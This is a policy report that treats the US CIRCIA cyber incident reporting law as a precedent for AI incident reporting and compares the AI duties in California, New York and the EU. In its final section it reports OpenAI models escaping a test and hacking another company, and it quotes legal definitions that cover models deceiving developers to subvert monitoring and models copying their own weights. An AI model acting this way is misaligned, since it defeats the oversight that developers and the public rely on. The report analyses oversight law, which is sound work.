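# Federal cyber incident reporting under CIRCIA as a precedent for AI incident reporting

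## What CIRCIA is and why it is compared with AI incident reporting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a United States federal law that requires organizations in critical infrastructure to notify the government when they suffer a serious cyberattack or pay a ransom. Critical infrastructure means the assets and networks behind essential services, which federal policy divides into 16 sectors, including energy, banking, health care and water. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CIRCIA also created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council, an interagency body that tries to harmonize the dozens of federal cyber reporting requirements. CIRCIA is relevant to AI policy largely because of this effort to consolidate requirements, since governments have begun to place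 reporting duties on AI companies as well.

Congress wrote the outline of the scheme and left CISA to set the details by regulation. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), gives the fullest account of how it would work. The final rule is overdue, and Mascellino (2026) reported on 10 November, in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, that it was still awaiting White House approval. Until it takes effect, no company has to report to CISA under CIRCIA. The law's value as a precedent therefore lies in its design and in more than four years of attempts to put it into practice, since there is no data yet on whether the reports do any good.

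### The attacks behind the law

Before CIRCIA, no single federal statute or regulation governed cyber incident reporting across the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Banks, defense contractors and some other companies had to report incidents to particular agencies. The government mostly relied on other victims to report voluntarily, and two attacks made that approach look dangerous.

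Intruders breached the networks of SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells network-management software, as early as January 2019. By the company's own estimate, nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised software update. DHS alerted federal agencies in December 2020, after FireEye, a security firm breached by the same attackers, had voluntarily disclosed its own breach. At a U.S. House hearing on an early version of the bill in September 2021, a committee member called that disclosure lucky and asked where the country would have been without it. In May 2021, ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) struck the business systems of the Colonial Pipeline Company and disrupted gasoline deliveries across much of the Southeast. When the Senate passed its bill, Roll Call described it as Congress's response to such attacks, which had left federal agencies struggling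 to work out who else was affected. Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency by raising fears of attacks on American infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*.

There was more than anecdotal evidence that voluntary reporting misses many attacks. *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace* (P'ng, 2025) describes how the FBI obtained the victim list of Hive, a ransomware group that had attacked more than 1,500 organizations. Only about 20 percent of the victims had reported to law enforcement. The victims were in more than eighty countries, so the figure is not a reporting rate for American companies, but this is one of the few cases in which anyone could compare reports with a list of actual attacks. P'ng attributes the failure to report to fear of bad publicity, the work of dealing with investigators, and uncertainty about which agency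 to call.

The SolarWinds case also shows that a reporting duty does nothing about an attack nobody has noticed, because it can only compel a company to share what it has discovered. The intruders got in almost two years before the government's alert, and for most of that time their victims did not know about them.

President Biden signed CIRCIA on 15 March 2022, as part of a large spending act. The law has two core duties:

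- A covered entity, the law's term for an organization that must report, has 72 hours to report a covered cyber incident, meaning one serious enough to qualify. The 72 hours run from the point at which the organization reasonably believes that the incident has occurred.
- A covered entity that pays a ransom after a ransomware attack has 24 hours from the payment to report it.

### The parts of a reporting duty

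Like any other incident-reporting duty, each of these two specifies who must report, which events must be reported, the deadline, who receives the report, and what the recipient may do with it.

The proposed rule would define covered entities as organizations in the 16 sectors that are too large to count as small businesses or that meet a criterion written for their sector. It would define covered incidents as "substantial" ones, such as an attack that stops the organization from delivering its goods or services. Congress set the deadlines in the statute but left both definitions to CISA, so the agency decides how many organizations and incidents the deadlines apply to.

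A reporting deadline has a length and a trigger, which is the event or state of knowledge that starts the clock. The trigger can matter more than the length. If a company sees odd activity on its network but doesn't reasonably believe an attack has occurred until two weeks later, a report on day 17 is on time, because the clock starts with that belief. The duty to report ransom payments leaves much less room for argument, because its clock starts when the company pays, a date recorded in its accounts.

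CISA must share each report with other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. P'ng thinks this still gives law enforcement too small a role and would have companies report to CISA and the FBI jointly. According to *CIRCIA*, a Congressional Research Service brief by Jaikaran (2024), agencies may use the reports to respond to cyber threats, prevent specific harms and investigate crimes. A regulator may not base a regulatory action on a report, but it may act on the same facts if it learns them another way, such as from the press or a whistleblower. The reports are exempt from public-records laws.

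Changing any one of these parts affects the others. The deadline limits what a report can contain, because three days into an incident a company may know little about it, and some of what it believes will turn out to be wrong. CISA acknowledges this and would let companies send what they have and correct it in supplemental reports. If a regulator could penalize a company based on its own report, the company would also have a motive to delay concluding that it "reasonably believes" an incident has occurred.

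### Two purposes, two kinds of report

Reporting duties differ so much largely because lawmakers want them for different purposes. CISA's proposed rule divides them into two groups, following a 2023 DHS report on the council's work. Most federal duties serve security in a broad sense, which includes national and economic security, public health and safety, and the continued running of vital services. The other federal duties, and nearly all state ones, protect privacy, consumers or investors. This second group includes data breach notification laws, which require a company to write to the people whose data it has lost.

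Reporting rules meant to protect security tend to have shorter deadlines than those meant to protect privacy or consumers. Almost all of the security rules require a report to a federal department or agency. The privacy and consumer rules often require notice to the affected individual, and sometimes to credit reporting agencies, in addition to or instead of a government office.

The pattern follows from what each recipient can do with the information. An agency that hears of a new attack technique within hours can warn the next target, even if the report is incomplete. Federal civilian agencies have one hour from discovery to report an incident to CISA under an older statute. An incomplete report is no use to a hospital patient, who needs to know whether the thieves took her records and what she should do about it, and the hospital may need weeks to find out. The Securities and Exchange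 Commission requires public companies to disclose a cyber incident only if it is material, which roughly means important enough to matter to an investor's decision, and a company cannot judge that until it has some idea of the damage.

The two purposes also require different levels of confidentiality. A company will describe its weaknesses more frankly to an agency that keeps the description confidential, whereas a notice to consumers has to reach the public to be useful. One theft of hospital records can therefore require a fast, technical and confidential report to CISA and a slower, plainer and public one to patients. These can't be combined into a single document, although a single office could receive the facts for both.

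CIRCIA falls on the security side. Congress put no statement of purpose in the text, so CISA inferred one from the legislative history and the duties that the law gives the agency. The sponsors announced the law's enactment in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters and Portman Landmark Provision Requiring Critical Infrastructure to Report Cyber Attacks*, which said the aim was for CISA to warn others, prepare for widespread effects and help restore essential systems. From this CISA drew two design principles, that it needs enough reports to see patterns and that it needs them quickly. Many commenters warned that too many reports would bury the important ones. CISA replied that it worried more about getting too few, and that technology could handle the volume. This reply is plausible for spotting trends in structured data, but less reassuring where a person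 has to read each report and decide whether to act.

### Ways of making duties fit together

A company that answers to several agencies may owe several reports about one attack. Harmonization is the general name for making separate duties fit together, and it covers measures of very different strength:

- Common definition: several agencies use one test for what counts as an incident. The council recommended a model definition for agencies to adopt where appropriate, as GAO records.
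- Common deadline: the clocks match. The federal regulator of credit unions gives them 72 hours from a reasonable belief, the same as CIRCIA, according to NAFCU's *Regulatory Comment CISA Cyber Incident Reporting*, a credit union trade group's submission on the proposed rule.
- Common form: agencies ask for the same information in the same layout. The council recommended a model reporting form as well.
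- Recognition: a report to one authority satisfies a duty owed to another. Under CIRCIA, a company that already sends another federal agency substantially similar information in a substantially similar time need not report again to CISA, provided that the two agencies have signed an interagency agreement, which the proposed rule calls a CIRCIA Agreement.
- Replacement: one duty takes the place of several. Congress could have repealed the separate federal cyber reporting duties and left only CIRCIA's. It chose otherwise, and CIRCIA expressly preserves the authority of every other agency.

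Common definitions, deadlines and forms make each report easier to prepare, but they don't reduce the number of reports. A company with five perfectly aligned reporting duties can write one report but must still send it five times. Even good alignment can be partial, as with the credit union regulator's rule, which closely tracks CIRCIA on the deadline and on what counts as an incident but has no separate duty to report a ransom payment. Only recognition and replacement reduce the number of reports, and both require more from the agencies. Recognition needs a negotiated agreement and a working way to pass reports along, while replacement needs an act of Congress and takes away a power that some agencies now hold. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White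 House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The published rule will show how much of that attention went into recognition.

State law raises the same problem. All 50 states have data breach laws, and an agreement between two federal agencies does not release a company from any of them. Congress would have to override those laws with federal law, which is called preemption. A federal law can set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more. If a federal statute allowed 72 hours to report and a state required a report within 24, a company would have to meet both deadlines under a floor. Under a ceiling, it would have to meet only the federal deadline, and the state would lose the faster warning it wanted.

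### The comparison with AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by how much computing power they use in training. California, New York and the European Union have already adopted rules requiring them to report incidents. American proposals for a federal duty raise the possibility of a single channel, in which a frontier developer would send its report to one national point, however many authorities then receive it. This is close to what CIRCIA's drafters wanted for cyberattacks, and an AI scheme would have to settle its own version of each part of the cyber scheme.

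The comparison is limited because a company that reports under CIRCIA is usually the victim of someone else's crime, while a frontier developer may have to report that its own model did something dangerous. That makes the developer more like the maker of a faulty product. The proposed CIRCIA rule describes an existing duty of this kind, which requires medical device manufacturers to tell the Food and Drug Administration when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if the user was at fault. A promise that regulators will not use a report against the company that sent it is easier to defend when that company is a crime victim than when it is a manufacturer.

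The timing is also more favorable for AI. When CIRCIA was enacted, dozens of federal cyber reporting duties were already in force, each tied to an agency, whereas the AI duties are few and new. It is unclear whether the cyber experience shows how to combine reporting duties or mainly shows the problems caused by waiting until there are dozens of them.

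## Overlapping cyber reporting duties and the council set up to align them

Congress knew that CIRCIA would add to existing reporting duties, and it asked DHS to list the ones that overlapped. The council drafted the list, and DHS sent it to Congress in September 2023. Twenty-two federal agencies ran 45 separate reporting requirements, and agencies were considering seven more new or amended ones, according to a law-firm summary by Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2023), *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*. The total excludes the breach laws of the 50 states, and a company with customers across the country may have to check all of them.

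### What the inventory found

The requirements had little in common except their subject. Deadlines ran from one hour to 60 days, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), the law firm Wiley Rein's summary of a DHS report. GAO, working from the same report, gives a wider range, from "immediately" to the end of the calendar year. The Department of Energy allows one hour, and the nuclear sector has one to eight hours. Rules that protect privacy or consumers allow between a week and two months.

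The triggers varied as much as the deadlines. Under some rules the clock started when a company discovered an incident, and under others when it had reasonable grounds to think one had happened. A few started it only once the company had formally decided that the incident was reportable, which gave companies that investigated slowly more time to report. Agencies also used different terms for how serious an incident had to be, such as "substantial loss", "serious impact" and "disruption", and they disagreed about whether an event still under investigation counted.

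Agencies also differed in how they accepted reports. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) quotes the DHS report's count of 13 forms and 10 websites. Only three of the 22 agencies accepted a form designed by another agency. Some agencies ran secure web portals, while others took a narrative by mail, fax or phone and gave no guidance on its format.

A company can owe two reports to one agency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires communications providers to report large outages, including those caused by cyberattacks. A separate FCC rule covers thefts of customers' calling records and similar data, so an attack that causes a large outage and exposes those records must be reported under both rules. Some operators of critical telecommunications infrastructure must also notify the Justice Department within 48 hours.

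Federal reporting requirements vary widely by sector. In financial services, Simon and colleagues count eight federal agencies with reporting requirements, though most banks deal with only some of them, depending on their charter and lines of business. Water is at the other extreme. GAO searched federal regulations again for *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) and found cybersecurity rules for private companies in nine sectors, not including water. This is limited evidence about water utilities, because local governments run most American water systems and GAO counted only rules for private entities. A water company with listed shares would also still owe disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But no federal agency appears to have a role in water like that of the bank regulators in banking, and for many water utilities CIRCIA may create the first federal duty to report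 a cyberattack.

For comparison with 2023, the same GAO review found 117 cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies, 48 of which required private companies to report incidents. Fifteen of the 48 were in financial services, still spread over eight agencies, and 11 were in transportation.

The increase from 45 to 48 is weak evidence that the reporting burden has grown, because the two totals count different things, though neither is wrong. The council counted requirements, while GAO generally counted parts of the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO's staff also had to judge what each part required, so another team might not get exactly the same result. The council and GAO classified the FCC's rules differently, for example. The council treated the outage rule and the customer-data rule as two incident-reporting duties, while GAO put only the customer-data rule in that category.

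Counts by sector can also give a wrong idea of what a single company must report. Only two of the 19 regulations GAO assigns to energy require incident reports, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy for utilities. GAO counted the pipeline security directives under transportation and the nuclear plant rules under nuclear. Most of an energy company's reporting duties therefore come from rules written for other sectors or for every company.

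### One attack on a hospital company

Suppose that a hospital chain with shares on a stock exchange suffers a ransomware attack. The attackers copy patient records, lock the hospitals' systems and demand payment, and the company pays. Suppose also that CISA's final rule is in force and covers the company. Three bodies of law then apply in addition to CIRCIA:

- The SEC's rules require listed companies to tell investors about material cyber incidents.
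- The breach notification rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patients, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it.
- State breach laws protect the residents of each state where the company has patients.

| Report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA incident report | Reasonable belief that a covered cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours | CISA | No |
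| CIRCIA ransom report | Payment of the ransom | 24 hours | CISA | No |
| SEC filing (Form 8-K) | The company's decision that the incident is material | Four business days | SEC and investors | Yes |
| HIPAA notice to patients | Discovery of the breach | No unreasonable delay, and 60 days at most | Each affected patient, plus local media for large breaches | Only the media notice |
| HIPAA report to HHS | Discovery of the breach | Same as for patients if 500 or more people are affected; once a year for smaller breaches | HHS | Yes, for breaches of 500 or more |
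| State breach notices | Usually discovery of the breach | Varies: a fixed number of days in some states, "without unreasonable delay" in others | Affected residents, and in many states the attorney general | Often |

State legislatures amend their breach laws frequently, so the last row gives a pattern instead of a number. Some states exempt health companies that have complied with HIPAA.

These reports fall due in an odd order. Suppose a company's systems lock early on a Monday, and by 9 a.m. its security team reasonably believes that an attack has occurred. The first report must reach CISA by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The company pays the ransom at noon on Wednesday, so a second report is due by noon on Thursday. On Friday the executives conclude that the attack is material, and they have until the following Thursday to tell investors. If the company knew from the first Monday that the attackers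 had taken patient records, it has until the ninth week to write to the patients. Investors could read about the theft about seven weeks before the patients receive a letter.

Much of the content is the same in every report. GAO sorts what agencies ask for into five categories: who is reporting, what the incident did, who was behind it, how the company responded, and how individuals can protect themselves. Every recipient in the table needs the first two. Details of the attacker and the response are most useful to CISA, while advice on self-protection matters mainly to patients. A common form could save the hospital from describing the attack six times, but the deadlines would stay the same and the hospital would still have to write to its patients.

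The table is also incomplete. Simon and colleagues note that if the attack affected a medical device, the company might have to report to the Food and Drug Administration as well. Businesses that sell compliance advice are already telling hospitals to prepare for parallel deadlines. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), from a company that sells secure email to health care providers, is partly a guide to meeting CISA's deadline alongside HIPAA's.

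CIRCIA addresses part of this overlap by requiring any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report to pass it to CISA within 24 hours, even if another law would otherwise forbid the disclosure. That duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and it doesn't excuse the hospital from any of its own reports. Whether the hospital could skip its report to CISA depends on the exception for substantially similar reports.

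### The council and its powers

Under the statute, as printed in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary of Homeland Security leads the council, whose whole task is to "coordinate, deconflict, and harmonize" federal incident reporting requirements. The Secretary must consult the White House budget director, the Attorney General, the National Cyber Director, the agencies responsible for each critical infrastructure sector, and any other appropriate agency. The provision gives no federal body additional regulatory authority.

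The council can study a rule issued by the SEC or the FCC and recommend a change, but either agency can decline. A neighboring section of the law directs DHS, acting through CISA and in consultation with the council, to review existing requirements periodically and "ensure" that they avoid conflict and duplication. That instruction applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and DHS has no means of ensuring this for other agencies' rules.

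According to GAO, more than 30 departments and agencies joined the council, and an under secretary at DHS ran it from day to day. It first met in July 2022. Its nonbinding report was due 180 days later but arrived eight months late, on 19 September 2023, because the agencies took longer than expected to review and clear the text. The delay is a small sign of how hard it is for so many agencies to agree on a document.

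### The eight recommendations

The most ambitious recommendation was a model definition of a reportable cyber incident. It covers an incident that leads to any of four results:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a network or information system;
- a disruption or serious harm to the organization's ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- access to, or disclosure of, nonpublic personal information about a significant number of people;
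- possible disruption to the operation of other critical infrastructure.

An incident still under investigation counts if it could reasonably lead to one of these outcomes. The council also suggested that agencies consider excluding thefts of data encrypted well enough that the thief can't use it. The definition is meant to serve both main purposes of reporting, since its third branch is about privacy and the others are mostly about security.

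The council proposed CIRCIA's own deadline of 72 hours after an organization reasonably believes an incident has occurred. An agency could set a shorter deadline where an incident threatens public health, safety or other critical national functions, and a longer one for losses of personal data that do not affect operations. These exceptions are sensible, but they are wide enough to preserve most of the variation the council had complained about. The nuclear sector could keep its one-hour deadline and HHS its 60-day deadline while following the model. The recommendation on triggers would constrain agencies more, because the council wanted every rule to use the same objective test of reasonable belief, whatever its deadline.

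The third recommendation covers when a company may delay telling the public about an attack, since public notice can tip off the attacker or expose a weakness that others have not yet fixed. The council's model text would allow a delay when the Attorney General or another appropriate law enforcement official informs the company that disclosure would pose a significant risk. Officials could extend the delay by up to 30 days at a time on a written request. Because the government makes the decision, a company could not delay notice merely to avoid embarrassment.

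The fourth was the common form, which would have a core of questions that every agency asks and extra modules for agencies with particular needs. In the hospital example, the company would fill in the core once and then add a module on patient records for HHS. Because some agencies' statutes limit what information they may collect, the council suggested a shorter version for them with only the permitted questions.

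The other four recommendations are more modest:

- The government should study how agencies could share the reports they receive. This is the recommendation closest to a single channel, and it proposes only an assessment.
- Agencies should accept updates to a first report, and should say which facts they need at the start and which can wait.
- Agencies should use terms such as "initial report" in the same sense.
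- CISA, law enforcement and regulators should talk to each other before they contact a victim, so that a company in the middle of a crisis does not answer the same questions for several officials.

The council knew that agencies could not do all this under existing law, so it made three proposals to Congress. The first would let agencies adopt the model provisions even where another statute prevents it. The second would give agencies the authority and funding to collect and share a common set of data. The third would exempt incident reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, because companies told the council that their protection depended on which agency they reported to.

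### What became of them

CISA is the clearest adopter of the council's model definition and model form. GAO reports that CISA drew on both "as appropriate" in its proposed rule. But even CISA changed the definition, leaving out the part about the personal information of many people and adding one about attacks that arrive through a cloud provider or another supplier. CISA belongs to the department that leads the council, so it was the agency most likely to adopt the model.

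There is little evidence of progress elsewhere. According to GAO, DHS had not reported on the status of its efforts to address the recommendations as of May 2026. It is unclear whether the council still meets, since GAO's 2026 review describes the council's 2023 report but mentions no later work. A voluntary forum of regulators, which the FCC's chair relaunched in 2022, has been inactive since late 2024.

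CISA's incident form is also still changing. Mascellino reports that in November 2026 CISA expanded it to ask for details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. This makes each report more useful to analysts, but it also makes CISA's questions less like those of an agency that only wants to know whose records the attackers took.

Agencies have continued to create new reporting duties. The SEC published its disclosure rule in August 2023, weeks before the council issued its report. Lawyers at Wiley Rein thought the council had come too late to affect the rule, and said the public disclosures it requires were at odds with most other reporting rules, including CIRCIA's. In June 2026 the FCC expanded its security requirements for companies that land submarine cables in the United States, which now include a standard on incident reporting.

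The largest addition would come from security and reporting rules that the government proposed in June 2026 for contractors that handle controlled unclassified information. This is sensitive but not classified data, such as Social Security numbers or weaknesses in infrastructure. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that contractors would have 72 hours from discovery to report unauthorized access, a limit the drafters chose to match CIRCIA. A January 2025 draft had allowed eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. Lawyers told Starks in October 2026 that the final version could come by the end of the year.

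This is the best evidence that harmonization can influence a new rule, but it also shows that matching deadlines achieve little. The contractor's clock starts when the contractor discovers an incident, and CISA's starts when the company reasonably believes one has occurred, so even the two 72-hour periods may not end together. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that contractors would still report to a contact at each agency instead of one central hub. Industry had asked for alignment, but the Aerospace Industries Association wanted 30 calendar days instead. An unnamed industry source told Starks that the 72-hour figure came from long negotiation between government and companies, not from any study of what works best.

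The council also may not deserve much credit for the 72-hour deadline. Congress wrote it into CIRCIA in 2022, a year and a half before the council adopted it. The credit union regulator had already matched the statute when the drafters of the contractor rule matched CISA's forthcoming rule, and the drafters might well have done so without the council.

### The National Cyber Director

The White House has run a parallel effort that covers security standards and audits as well as incident reports. Federal law gives the office of the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, the job of coordinating efforts to streamline cyber regulation. In the summer of 2023, the office asked industry where the rules conflicted. In an April 2024 memorandum, the president told the director to coordinate harmonization across the agencies and told DHS to write a harmonization plan by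 April 2025. The director's office published a summary of industry's answers in June 2024.

The change of administration interrupted this work. CISA officials told GAO that the executive branch paused work under the memorandum, including harmonization, after a March 2025 executive order called for a review of all critical infrastructure policy. The review was still under way in June 2026. A new national cyber strategy, issued in March 2026, again included a promise to streamline regulation, but by July the White House had not released plans for carrying it out. In September 2025 and again in June 2026, GAO asked the director's office about its role. The office did not answer, nor did it comment on GAO's draft.

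### What companies told GAO

In 2025 and 2026, GAO assembled three panels of industry representatives and published a report on each. The first panel, in May 2025, led to *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). GAO later wrote that participants in the first two panels found incident reporting often duplicative. Several said that reporting to multiple agencies took time away from responding to the attack or strengthening their defenses.

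GAO held its second panel on 17 September 2025, with seven people from seven different sectors. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that water was one of the sectors and that the businesses wanted agencies to agree on common definitions of key terms. *GAO report on cybersecurity reg harmonization includes credit union perspective*, from America's Credit Unions, a trade group with a member on the panel, lists further requests, including new legislation, measures of whether regulations are effective, and a working group of federal agencies to harmonize cyber rules. Companies asked for this working group even though a council much like it, with more than 30 agencies and incident reporting as its only subject, had already existed for three years.

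The third panel met for three hours on 16 July 2026, with two representatives each from energy, finance and health care. Geller (2026), in *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, reports that they identified conflicting and redundant rules that they said made their jobs much more difficult. In Ampyx Cyber's more detailed account, finance participants described one incident with three reporting deadlines: 72 hours for the credit union regulator, 24 to 72 hours under CISA's proposed rule, and four business days under the SEC's. Each rule defined an incident differently. Health care participants described the same overlap as in the hospital example, where CIRCIA, SEC and HIPAA requirements all apply. Energy participants named eight federal regulations they considered duplicative or conflicting.

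These panels are weak evidence. GAO chose the third panel's participants from organizations that had already filed comments on CISA's proposal or the National Cyber Director's questions, so they already had complaints. When GAO writes that "a few" participants held a view, it means one or two. Trade associations also have an interest in fewer rules. Readers can confirm the overlap from the deadlines in the regulations, but the panels cannot establish how much time organizations lose to duplicate reports, and no one appears to have measured it.

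The electricity industry has also had a small success in aligning its reports. Utilities must file one report with the Department of Energy and another under the reliability standards that govern the power grid, but Ampyx Cyber notes that they may already use the Department's form for the second. The two regimes still have different reporting thresholds, and the arrangement has had little testing, since utilities filed only 16 reports under the reliability standard in four years. But it shows that two authorities with separate mandates can share a form without merging their reporting requirements.

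### Attempts to create binding power

Some legislators concluded that persuasion was not enough, and in July 2024 Senators Gary Peters, who had also sponsored CIRCIA, and James Lankford introduced the Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act. The bill would have set up an interagency committee under the National Cyber Director to write a common framework for cyber rules and test it with a few regulators. It would also have brought in independent regulators such as the SEC, which the White House has traditionally had less power to direct. The Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill, but that Congress ended without passing it. The sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, and GAO's July 2026 account of harmonization efforts mentions no such law.

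Even this bill stopped well short of letting one body rewrite another's rules, and there is a reasonable case for that caution. Congress told the SEC to protect investors and expects it to decide what they need to know. A committee that could lengthen the SEC's deadline to make reporting easier for hospitals would change how much protection investors get, even though its members would answer to Congress for cybersecurity and not for the stock market.

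Healey thinks harmonization will keep failing until governments work out what they need each report for, because the decision a report is meant to inform should determine its deadline and contents. This fits the evidence better than agency stubbornness alone. Another essay in Lawfare, the legal journal that published Healey's, lists separate legal mandates among the causes of disharmony, since each agency collects reports to advance the mission its own statute gives it. The essay also lists bureaucratic inertia, which more likely explains 13 forms and 10 websites, because no agency needs its own web portal to carry out its mission.

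### The lesson for AI reporting

The cyber record suggests that a coordinating council for AI incidents could do a good job of drawing up a list of reporting duties, a shared vocabulary and a common form. It could also influence rules that agencies had not yet written, especially if Congress had already set a definition and a deadline in statute for them to copy. CIRCIA's deadline spread through the cyber rules in this way.

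A council set up to align reporting duties could do little about those already in force. If Congress first gave a financial regulator, a health regulator and an AI safety body separate powers to demand reports from frontier developers, and then set up a council to align them, that council would face the same problem as the cyber one. Some agencies could not lawfully collect the common data or adopt the common deadline, and the council would have to ask Congress to permit it.

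The three proposals that the cyber council sent to Congress are therefore a useful checklist for the first federal AI reporting law. Such a law could authorize all relevant agencies to use a common definition and form, let them collect and share the same core facts, and give a report the same confidentiality whichever agency receives it. These provisions are much easier to enact before any agency has its own rule to defend.

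If Congress fixes a definition of an AI incident now, it may leave out the kind of event that matters most in three years. Regulators had years of experience with data breaches before anyone wrote a model definition, but they have much less experience with serious AI incidents. This is a reason to let one named agency revise the shared definition by regulation and to require the other agencies to follow its revisions. The cyber council never had that power, and without it any agency could depart from the common definition.

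## AI incident duties in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. The EU duty has applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's begins on 1 January 2027. The two states define a reportable incident the same way, but a developer could still face three deadlines, each starting at a different moment. So far, incidents the laws don't cover have been a bigger problem than duplicate reporting. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked another company, California officials said the event did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

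### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

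Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident. The California Assembly's *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
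- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

A model's deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model behaving in one of a few listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion.

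The developer must report the incident to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the statute's text in the legal database Counsel Stack, the report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also report incidents.

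Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. This duty applies even when no incident has occurred, so it could give the state some warning of dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes that the state attorney general can seek civil penalties, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation. Only large developers face these penalties. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

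### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out much broader. According to Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The clock started when developers learned of the incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. An event could qualify merely by suggesting that the model might cause critical harm. Examples included unauthorized access to the model's weights and the model acting on its own without a user's request.

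That version never took effect. Hochul had signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amended Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended Act closely tracks SB 53, with a few important differences. New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, and its test for a large developer now depends on revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Wiley Rein's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state.

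The 72-hour limit remained, but its trigger changed. Under the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the law's trigger the same way. Reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, this office will also enforce parts of the Act, alongside the attorney general.

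Companies that wanted one rule for both states got most of what they asked for, but this required New York to give up a definition that covered near misses. The cyber council had recommended common definitions to reduce the burden of reporting. New York's experience shows that a common definition can also reduce the number of events anyone has to report.

### The EU duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, so some models fall under the EU duty but neither state's.

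The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much wider than the states' list. If a model caused a long power cut that hurt nobody and cost $200 million, the provider might have to report it to the EU but not to California or New York.

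"Without undue delay" is vague, and companies get actual numbers from a voluntary code. Independent experts led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set a deadline for a first report according to the kind of harm:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights elsewhere;
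- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes, in describing the rule on infrastructure, that a reasonable suspicion is enough. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the provider follows its first report with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The reporting must eventually cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. Signatories also promise to check sources such as press reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents.

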